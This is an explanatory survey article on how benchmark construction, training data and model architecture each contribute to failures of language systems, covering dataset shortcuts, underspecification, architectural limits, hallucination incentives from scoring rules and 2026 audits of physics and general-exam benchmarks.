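# Benchmark construction and model architecture as causes of failure in language systems

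## What it means to blame the benchmark or the architecture

A language system is a program that takes in text and returns text or a label. It may answer questions, book a restaurant table through a conversation, or turn an English request into a database query (semantic parsing). Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. When a system does badly on one, researchers usually try to build a better system. In the early 2020s, several groups argued that this often fails to address the cause, because a faulty test or poor training examples can lower a system's score as much as a poor design can. Judging that argument requires distinguishing the test, the training examples and the design, and explaining what it means to blame one of them.

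### One test question and the system that answers it

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) use the question of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich" to show how a test can go wrong. The question belongs to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A task is a skill, and a benchmark scores how well a system performs it. A benchmark needs a task definition, a set of items (the individual questions), a gold label for each item (the answer that counts as correct) and a scoring rule, such as the percentage of items the system gets right. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether an answer matches the gold label. Benchmark construction includes choosing what to ask, how to collect items and labels, how to split the data and how to score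 answers.

A language system's architecture is how its components connect and pass information. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets each position in the text draw directly on other positions. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the architecture, using data and an objective, which for most language models is to predict the next piece of text. A decoding procedure then picks words from the probabilities the model computes.

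Suppose the gold label for the burrito item is "no" and a system answers "yes". This may be a measurement fault, in which an item, gold label or grader is wrong and the score misstates what the system did. Bowman and Dahl think most US English speakers would answer "no", but note that many pedants and regulatory officials have argued for "yes". If the label is that open to dispute, the lost point is weak evidence about the system.

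The label may instead be correct and the training data bad. Suppose that training pairs whose sentences shared most of their words were nearly always labelled "yes". A system could then do well by counting shared words, such as the three in "Ed ate a". Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the gold label in one dataset without being what the task is about. This is a training-data fault, in which the data taught the wrong behaviour or left out the right one.

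An architecture can be at fault because its structure cannot represent the required behaviour. For example, a system that represents a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word gives "Ed thanked Ana" and "Ana thanked Ed" the same sum, so no amount of training data could teach it who thanked whom. In milder cases, the structure could represent the right rule, but the model does not readily learn it because it tends to settle on another rule that fits the training data equally well. This tendency is called the model's inductive bias.

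Some failures come from neither the benchmark nor the architecture. A model may have too few parameters. Its training objective may reward the wrong thing, or its decoding settings may turn sound probabilities into poor text. The test software, which sets the wording of the prompt and passes the answers along, can also lower a score. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites experiments in which small alterations moved models up or down eight ranks on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It also cites a review of 212 papers, of which only 20.7% controlled prompt wording and decoding settings well enough to compare models fairly.

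The effects of model size and training data are easily mistaken for effects of architecture. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recounts how transformers displaced recurrent networks. Transformers were much easier to scale up, and next-word prediction didn't require human annotation, so companies could train on whatever text they found on the internet. Architecture, size and training data all changed within a few years, so the rise in scores over that period cannot, by itself, show which change caused it.

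### Who supplies the training data

Older benchmarks usually had a training section, a validation section for tuning and a test section, all from roughly the same source. A flaw in how the benchmark was built could therefore affect both what systems learned and how they scored. If the shared-word shortcut worked in all three sections, systems learned it from the training section and scored well by using it on the test section.

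Today's benchmarks usually supply only the test. Evaluation designers once specified both training and test sets, but developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. The training and test data can therefore overlap without anyone outside knowing. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 flagship models and found enough public information to judge the overlap for nine. They also cite a check in which OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) solved all ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Such overlap is hard to place among the three faults, because the items and gold labels may be correct and the score can still mislead because of what the developer trained on.

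The change also splits the argument about dataset design in two. Before, one team's choices could cause both measurement faults and training-data faults. Now a benchmark's designers are mainly responsible for measurement faults, and a model's developers for training-data faults. The Max Planck Institute describes a way to regain some of the old control by training every model a little further on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

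### Changing one thing at a time

As a working test, a factor is to blame for a failure if changing that factor alone removes the failure. Testing for a measurement fault takes little work, since it only involves correcting the label, rescoring the same answers, and checking whether the failure disappears. Testing for the other two kinds of fault requires training a system again.

Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, noticed that the test can convict two suspects at once. The data are responsible if the same algorithm would have done better on more representative data. The algorithm is at fault if a different one would have done better on the same data. Both can be true of a single failure. (Their "algorithm" is broader than architecture and takes in the training objective as well.)

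In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train two architectures, A and B, on an old dataset and separately on a new one, keeping size, objective and everything else equal. They then give all four systems the same test.

| | Old training data | New training data | Gain from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Architecture B | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| Gain from B over A | 10 | 3 | |

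The data effect is 25 points for A and 18 for B. The architecture effect is 10 points on the old data and 3 on the new. The two factors interact, since improving either one reduces the effect of the other by 7 points (18 − 25 = −7 and 3 − 10 = −7).

How much of the total improvement, from 60 to 88, is credited to the data depends on which change is made first. A team that changes the data first would credit 25 points to data and 3 to architecture, while a team that starts with the architecture would credit 18 to data and 10 to architecture. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 21.5 for data and 6.5 for architecture. Yona and colleagues develop a more elaborate average by adapting the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, to compare an algorithm with a baseline across random subsets of the training data. In one of their experiments, an algorithm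 performed worse than its baseline partly because some training labels were wrong, and their method attributed only part of the gap to the algorithm.

An average like this divides credit fairly, but it is still a convention. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the underlying point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article), using the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar and the other only sets bricks, comparing the two volumes doesn't show who built more of the wall.

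In the table, even the smaller data effect (18 points) exceeds the larger architecture effect (10), but this holds only for these two architectures and these two datasets. Suppose a third architecture, C, scores 30 on the old data and 50 on the new. Between B and C, the architecture effect is 40 points on the old data and 38 on the new, while the data effect is 18 for B and 20 for C, so architecture now has the larger effect. Lewontin gave the same warning about shares of variance, which hold only for the mix of cases sampled. Whether data or architecture matters more therefore depends on which alternatives are compared.

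Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a real case in the textbook chapter *Datasets*. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, kept pace with neural networks on early digit-recognition benchmarks, which is one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Neural networks were clearly superior on ImageNet, a later and much larger collection of photographs, so the earlier comparisons had hidden most of the effect of architecture.

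The interaction depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Most of it disappears if we measure the share of errors removed instead of points gained. The new data remove 62.5% of A's errors and 60% of B's, while switching from A to B removes 25% of errors on the old data and 20% on the new. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) describes the same problem in psychology. Repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it. This effect usually looks larger for ambiguous statements when measured in percentages, but it can be constant on a transformed scale.

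B ranks above A in both columns of the invented table, and there is some evidence that such consistency is common. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by about five years' worth of progress, but the models that had done better on the old tests tended to do better on the new ones. A flawed benchmark may therefore give every system an inaccurate score and still rank the better architecture higher. The evidence comes from image classification, though, and the Max Planck Institute cautions that rankings are less stable on benchmarks that pool many language tasks.

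### How the argument took shape

In 2021, Bowman and Dahl complained mostly that benchmark scores were too high. Systems had approached or passed the human baseline on all nine tasks of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, while failing simple checks of the same skills. Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for benchmarks. Good performance on a benchmark should imply robust performance on the task within its domain. Labels should be accurate and unambiguous. A benchmark should be large or hard enough to detect real differences, and it should expose harmful social biases rather than reward them.

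The third criterion requires more test items as systems improve. By their account, detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, and detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They also rejected the popular remedy of collecting only items that some current model gets wrong, because a new model can then top the ranking by making different mistakes. Their position paper makes a good case that benchmarks were failing, but it does not measure how much of any system's failure came from the benchmark.

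For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI for high-stakes uses such as health care and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and surfaces later. In a given project, 45.3% reported two or more. One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed the predicted locations, the team learned that most past attacks were missing from its training data. Interviewees blamed incentives, because work on models brought publications and jobs while data work brought little recognition.

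The 92% figure comes from people's reports about their own projects, and only five of the 53 participants worked mainly on language. The study did not count failures due to architecture, so it cannot show whether data or architecture causes more failures. It does support the claim that data faults are common and that builders have little incentive to look for them.

People may also disagree about what a task is. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6. No task got a 6 from everyone, and ratings for natural language inference and sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6. The sample leaned towards academics, and few ratings fell below 4, so the results don't show widespread confusion.

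Still, Subramonian and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of disagreement about a benchmark. People may understand the task differently, or they may agree on the task but disagree about how well the benchmark measures it. Better labelling can settle only the second kind. Whether the burrito item contains a measurement fault depends on whether the task is to predict what most speakers would say or to apply a legal definition of "sandwich".

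Later work has mostly added to the list of things to check. Gevers and colleagues sort known problems by whether something other than the intended skill drives the score, whether results carry over to other settings, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether the test measures the skill at all. They found that most proposed remedies fix only a few of these problems, and they provide checklists for benchmark makers and users.

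The claim about data has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that data matter more than architecture. Andrew Ng, a prominent teacher of machine learning, comes close to it in the letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, where he writes that for many practical applications, improving the data is more effective than improving the code, including models and algorithms. But his claim is about where effort helps most, and he limits it to "many" applications. The weak version is that data can matter as much as architecture. In *Data Excellence for AI*, Lease and Paritosh (2022) start from the still weaker claim that performance depends on both, and argue that research has neglected data. A few well-controlled cases would be enough to establish the weak version. Establishing the strong version would require a fair sample of the datasets and architectures that people actually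 choose between, and the invented table shows how easily a different sample could reverse the result.

Evidence about the cause of a failure can come from proofs, audits or experiments. A proof can show that an architecture cannot represent some behaviour, or that a dataset does not determine the right rule. Audits of tests, such as those of the MultiWOZ dialogue benchmark, count wrong labels and cases of unfair grading. Audits of training corpora find shortcuts and gaps, but cannot alone show that these caused a system to fail. An experiment that changes only the data measures the effect of that change for one architecture, and an experiment that changes only the architecture measures the effect for one dataset. Detecting an interaction between data and architecture requires testing both architectures with both datasets.

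## Theoretical arguments about what data and architecture can each cause

A proof can rule out an explanation of a failure before anyone trains a model. But every proof depends on assumptions that real datasets and models only partly meet.

### Single words that predict the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the claim that no single word should predict the right answer in a test of language understanding. A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader knows the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single word. In a three-label task such as natural language inference (the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither), each label should have a probability of one third whatever word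 appears, and models can use any departure from that as a shortcut.

Small departures also arise by chance, so Gardner and colleagues test whether a departure is too large for chance to explain. For a word that occurs in n items, they compute

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p is the share of those items with a given label and p₀ is the share expected in an unbiased dataset. The denominator is the typical size of a chance departure. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 items and 40% of them have the label "contradiction". The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667/1,000) = 0.0149, so z = 0.0667/0.0149, or about 4.5.

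For one word, chance would produce a z that high about four times in a million. But testing more words produces more false alarms, and SNLI, an inference dataset that Gardner and colleagues examined, has about 28,000 different words. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the cut-off near 5. The word in the example falls just short, but it would reach the cut-off if it occurred in 1,250 items with the same 40% share.

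Collecting more data makes a bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. Gardner and colleagues consider a two-label task in which annotators discard a fraction r of the items that pair a word with a label they don't expect, and replace them with new ones. Among items containing the word, the expected label's share then rises from one half to 1/(2 − r), or 55.6% if r is 0.2. With 100 such items, the z-statistic is 1.1, which is not statistically significant. With 10,000, it is 11.

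Models seem to pick up such signals. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The probability it gave to "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for words with the highest z for that label than for words with the lowest. The difference was 2.2 points for another model, trained on an inference dataset about a hundredth the size. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

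One way to remove single-word biases is to edit existing items slightly and label them again. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that this works if the edits change the label half the time. They treat the result as a guideline because human edits never meet the assumptions exactly. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the label about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost every word in the edited questions passed the test for bias. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

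Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost no natural dataset could satisfy the definition, which requires that no single word predict the label. For example, restaurant reviews might say either "great" or "disappointing", with or without "not". For "not" to predict nothing, writers must use it equally often in positive and negative reviews. For "great" to predict nothing as well, half of the positive reviews must say "not disappointing" and half of the negative ones "not great". People don't write like that, and a richer grammar would add more conditions like these.

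Eisenstein also points out that the definition groups together correlations that differ in an important way. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "great" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of a sentence, but replacing "great" with "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes. Label counts cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) builds on this distinction and argues that the label does depend on most of the suspicious features in language tasks.

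Balancing single words may not be enough to prevent shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorize the four pairs, and it would then call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would block that shortcut, but it would leave the model nothing to learn, because only the pairs determine the label.

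Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that full balance is desirable. Readers fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. If gifts made people happy in only half the items, a model couldn't learn that default. These replies leave the z test useful for finding suspicious words, but they undermine the claim that every correlation it finds is a training-data fault.

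### Several rules that fit the same data

Both a rule that combines the meanings of the words and a rule that memorizes the pairs fit the four-phrase training set, and nothing in the data favours either. More generally, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may still behave very differently on data from elsewhere.

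An enormous number of rules usually fit a dataset. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A dataset that labels 1,000 of them yes or no leaves 24 unlabeled, and 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) agree with every label. Language allows vastly more inputs than any dataset can cover.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Gardner and colleagues argue that this is likely to cause trouble with language, because many learning methods are biased toward simple rules. In one common form of simplicity, changing a single feature rarely changes the output, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its label. A model with this bias may therefore learn a wrong rule that fits the data as well as the correct one. Training on pairs of nearly identical items with different labels would help to exclude the wrong rule.

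D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected some of the surgeons' knowledge, so any model that got the best possible score on those images had to use them. In a conflict like this, every well-trained model should show the same defect. When the training procedure is underspecified, two runs that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (which sets the model's starting parameters), can produce models with different defects.

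To check whether data and architecture together determine a behaviour, researchers can train the same architecture on the same data with several random seeds, then compare the models on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out items miss. If a defect appears with some seeds but not others, the data and architecture did not determine it. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

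A team could fix such a failure by adding "not very good" to the training set or by choosing an architecture that more readily combines the meanings of words. If either change alone would work, both data and architecture are causes of the failure. The theory doesn't determine which change would take fewer resources or fix more failures.

### Limits on what an architecture can do

Architecture alone can cause errors. The dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He", which should continue "his mind". Both end in "out of", so such a model makes the same predictions for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it errs at least half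 the time, however much text it was trained on.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how many different strings a model with a fixed-size memory can read and then repeat. These models include recurrent networks and newer designs such as Mamba, and they use less memory than transformers on long texts. A memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states. Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on its memory's state, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. If there are more possible strings than that, it cannot copy them all.

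Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One token carries log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, so a random string of 500 tokens carries about 7,805 bits. Each missing bit halves the share of strings the model can copy. With 7,800 bits it can copy at most about one string in 28, and with 7,700 bits it can copy practically none.

Transformers avoid this limit because their memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It searches the input for the last few tokens it wrote, then writes the token that follows them there. This method can fail only if the input contains the same run of tokens twice.

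The fixed memories of real models are much larger than the ones in this calculation. Jelassi and colleagues note that even 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from such a vocabulary. Ordinary prose is also more predictable than a random string, so it takes fewer bits to store. The proof therefore can't explain why a real model fails to copy 500 tokens.

A model may not learn to use the memory it has. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, which carry only about 1,400 bits. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. This difference is an effect of architecture, but on how readily a model learns the task, so more data might overcome it. Measurements of trained models on retrieval tasks suggest the same.

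Transformers have limits of their own. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) considers the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, where changing any one symbol changes the answer. A transformer combines the symbols through attention, which gives them weights that add up to 1. If the scores that determine the weights stay between −B and B, no symbol in a string of length n can have a weight above e²ᴮ/n. For B = 1, that limit is 0.7% for 1,000 symbols and 0.07% for 10,000.

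One changed symbol therefore moves the output less and less as strings grow, and the model's confidence in the right answer falls towards chance. Adding a fixed number of layers doesn't change this. The proof assumes that the scores stay bounded and that no later step magnifies small differences, although normalization in real transformers can. It also applies only to a model that answers immediately. A model that first writes a running tally can solve the task in small steps.

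### Facts that the training data cannot supply

No change of architecture would prevent other failures. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) study arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern connects the question with the answer. If no text mentions a person's birthday, a model can only guess among 365 days.

To estimate how often a model will face such questions, they adapt an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur once, roughly 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate of a model trained to predict text is no lower than

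s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model gives to its likelier responses and how often those responses occur in the training text. With s = 20%, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples the bound drops below 8%, so it is informative only for large collections.

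A model can avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", but then δ is large, unless the training text gives that answer just as often. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, so the wrong answers come partly from missing data and partly from the training objective. Further training can teach a model to say it doesn't know the birthday, even though it cannot supply the date.

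The theorem doesn't cover every invented fact. Models have often made up references to books and articles. Real references tend to appear in many places, so facts that appear only once are unlikely to explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

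Developers already train models to make fewer such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue in both papers that models keep guessing because benchmarks reward it. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

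L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the one that guesses scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers, and the one that abstains scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser drops to about 40 and the other stays at 60. Real models show a similar pattern. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

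If this argument holds, a benchmark can make a system behave worse even when every gold label is right and the score accurately counts correct answers. The harm would arise before the system is scored, when developers choose data, architectures and training methods that raise the score.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this argument by giving the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, all four scored higher if the prompt stated the rule. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

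The same experiment shows how scoring could discourage a useful fix. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this method reduced errors but also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

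Other tests found that models barely respond to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Experiments in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave a similar result, even when models were told to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement, since SimpleQA covers obscure facts while Mohamadi and colleagues used mathematics, medicine and science.

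Changing the scoring during training has a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics problems without changing its architecture. They gave it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose from nearly none to 34%. A penalty of 1 struck a better balance, reducing wrong answers to 6.25% while the model still got 87.6% of the problems right. Too high a penalty can train a model never to answer, as a penalty of 20 did in a similar experiment with logic puzzles.

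These results support the claim that rewards shape guessing, but nobody has yet shown that developers would build more cautious models if the popular leaderboards changed their scoring. Kalai and colleagues also object that users rarely say how confident a system should be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold differs from ordinary use. They add that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and treats a trivial error like a dangerous one.

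### Failures that theory leaves open

In extreme cases, theory can show whether data or architecture causes a failure. The two-word model could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind" however much data it had, and no architecture can recover a birthday that nobody wrote down. Most failures are harder to attribute. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. They attributed this to the way language models receive text, in chunks such as "D" and "EEP" that hide the individual letters. But DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training the same base model further, spells the word out and counts correctly. The model's structure made the task hard to do in one step, and different training enabled it to do the task in several. No theorem predicts which failures retraining can fix, so researchers have to change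 the data or the model and measure what happens.

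## Audits of test questions, answers and graders

Before changing a model or its training data, researchers can check whether the answers that a benchmark counts as wrong are in fact wrong. In an audit, people who know the subject re-read the questions, gold labels and model answers, and identify the source of each error. Several audits published in 2026 led to much higher scores for leading models. The share of such a rise that reflects a faulty test depends on which items the auditors checked and what they did with the faulty ones.

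### Six physics benchmarks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Physicists who used such models in their own work thought more highly of them. To find out whether the score or the physicists' opinion was right, Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physics faculty and graduate researchers audit six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Three of these (UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics) take their questions mainly from existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark (the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (research-level physics).

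The reviewers gave each case one of three labels. In a model error, the question and gold label were sound and the model's answer was wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer was right but the grader rejected it. In a benchmark error, the question or the gold label was defective. Grader errors and benchmark errors are both measurement faults.

PHYBench's grader compares how two formulas are written, and it gave zero to a GPT-5.6-Sol answer that was equal to the gold label. The question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth ball resting on top, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the gold label was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the gold label.

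Some benchmark errors were just as obvious. A PRISM-Physics question offered three possible flight times for an electron but gave none of the distance or timing data needed to work out the answer.

On the three benchmarks from existing sources, reviewers attributed 91 of the 152 cases they audited to grader errors, 57 to benchmark errors and 4 to the model. On HLE-Physics, they attributed 86 of 98 cases to the benchmark and 8 to the model. Ansari and colleagues then repaired or dropped the faulty questions and retested the models, using a language model as the grader for all six benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose on all six, reaching 78.7% on HLE-Physics.

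### How much of the rise comes from selection

Reviewers saw only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on all five attempts for HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and on a single attempt for PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Ansari and colleagues dropped the questions with benchmark errors from all four benchmarks. They kept every question the model had passed and did not check those questions for errors.

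Dropping faulty questions only from those a model failed can raise its score even if faults are equally common among the questions it passed. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 questions, and 20 of the passed questions and 20 of the failed ones are faulty. Dropping only the faulty questions it failed raises the score to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Dropping all the faulty questions leaves the score at 30 out of 60, or 50%.

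The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's scores before and after the audit. The fourth column is the highest score that dropping questions alone could have produced, assuming the model never got a dropped question right.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before (%) | Highest score from dropping alone (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5 | 30.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 94.6 |
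| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0 | 100 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3 | 41.9 | 87.5 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions could have added only about 4 or 5 points, so nearly all of the rise in score came from replacing the grader. On HLE-Physics, dropping questions could account for the whole rise. The model answered the equivalent of about 96 of 202 questions correctly before the audit and 91 of 116 after it.

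Reviewers didn't check the questions that the model passed, which may have inflated the HLE-Physics result by a few points but is unlikely to reverse it. Questions with wrong gold labels should be removed, because a correct answer to them can't score. Of the 116 questions that remained, the model passed 104 within five attempts, and adding the 4 grader errors makes 108, or 93%. If half of the 104 were also faulty and reviewers had dropped them too, the result would be 56 out of 64, or 88%.

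The totals don't show how uncertain the labels are. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases from these four benchmarks and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the benchmark, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. Reviewers also labelled a case as a benchmark error whenever the question or gold label was defective, even if the model had made a mistake too.

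CMT-Benchmark provides cleaner evidence because reviewers checked all 50 questions, regardless of the model's answers, and Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after the repairs. The reviewers found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose by 26 points. But only one reviewer handled each question, and a repair that states a missing assumption may also make the question easier.

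CritPt's rise of 55 points came mostly from differences in evaluation. Its gold labels are secret, so reviewers solved 56 of the 70 problems and used their solutions as labels. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone had changed a question. Leaving out 14 problems can't explain the higher score, because the model would still have scored 66% overall if it had failed all of them. The official grader or gold labels may be wrong, or the two teams may have run the model differently. Reviewers could also use AI tools to solve the problems, which might have brought their answers closer to the model's. But Ansari and colleagues point out that Anthropic corrected CritPt separately and that its model, Claude Fable 5.1, then scored 88.4%.

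Auditors can look for suspect questions by comparing weaker and stronger models, as well as by examining failures. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models from weakest to strongest, gave each of them every question 20 times, and flagged questions on which weaker models did unexpectedly better than stronger ones. They flagged about half of GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, but less than a tenth of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A flag is only a reason to check a question more closely, and it depends on which models are compared. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they flagged 3.8% of questions with one family of models and 28.1% with a mixed group.

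### Audits of a general exam and a data-engineering test

The physics reviewers had to choose one of three labels, even when the right answer was hard to establish. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam but didn't force a decision on each one. They confirmed 668, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or nobody on the project had the specialist knowledge to decide.

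Models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam after the repairs, and 30 to 40 points on items with a corrected question or gold label. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole exam and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the corrected items. These gains would fit if corrected items made up about a quarter of the exam, since a quarter of 38 points is 9.5. The original exam had understated every model's ability, but the seven models with published scores stayed in the same order after the corrections, apart from a tie that was broken.

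Models helped produce these corrections, though experts made the final decisions. Repeated failure by several strong models could prompt experts to re-examine a question, and models also generated some of the proposed repairs. All seven models scored higher on the corrected items than on the exam as a whole. The mix of subjects or the models' role in the repairs might explain this.

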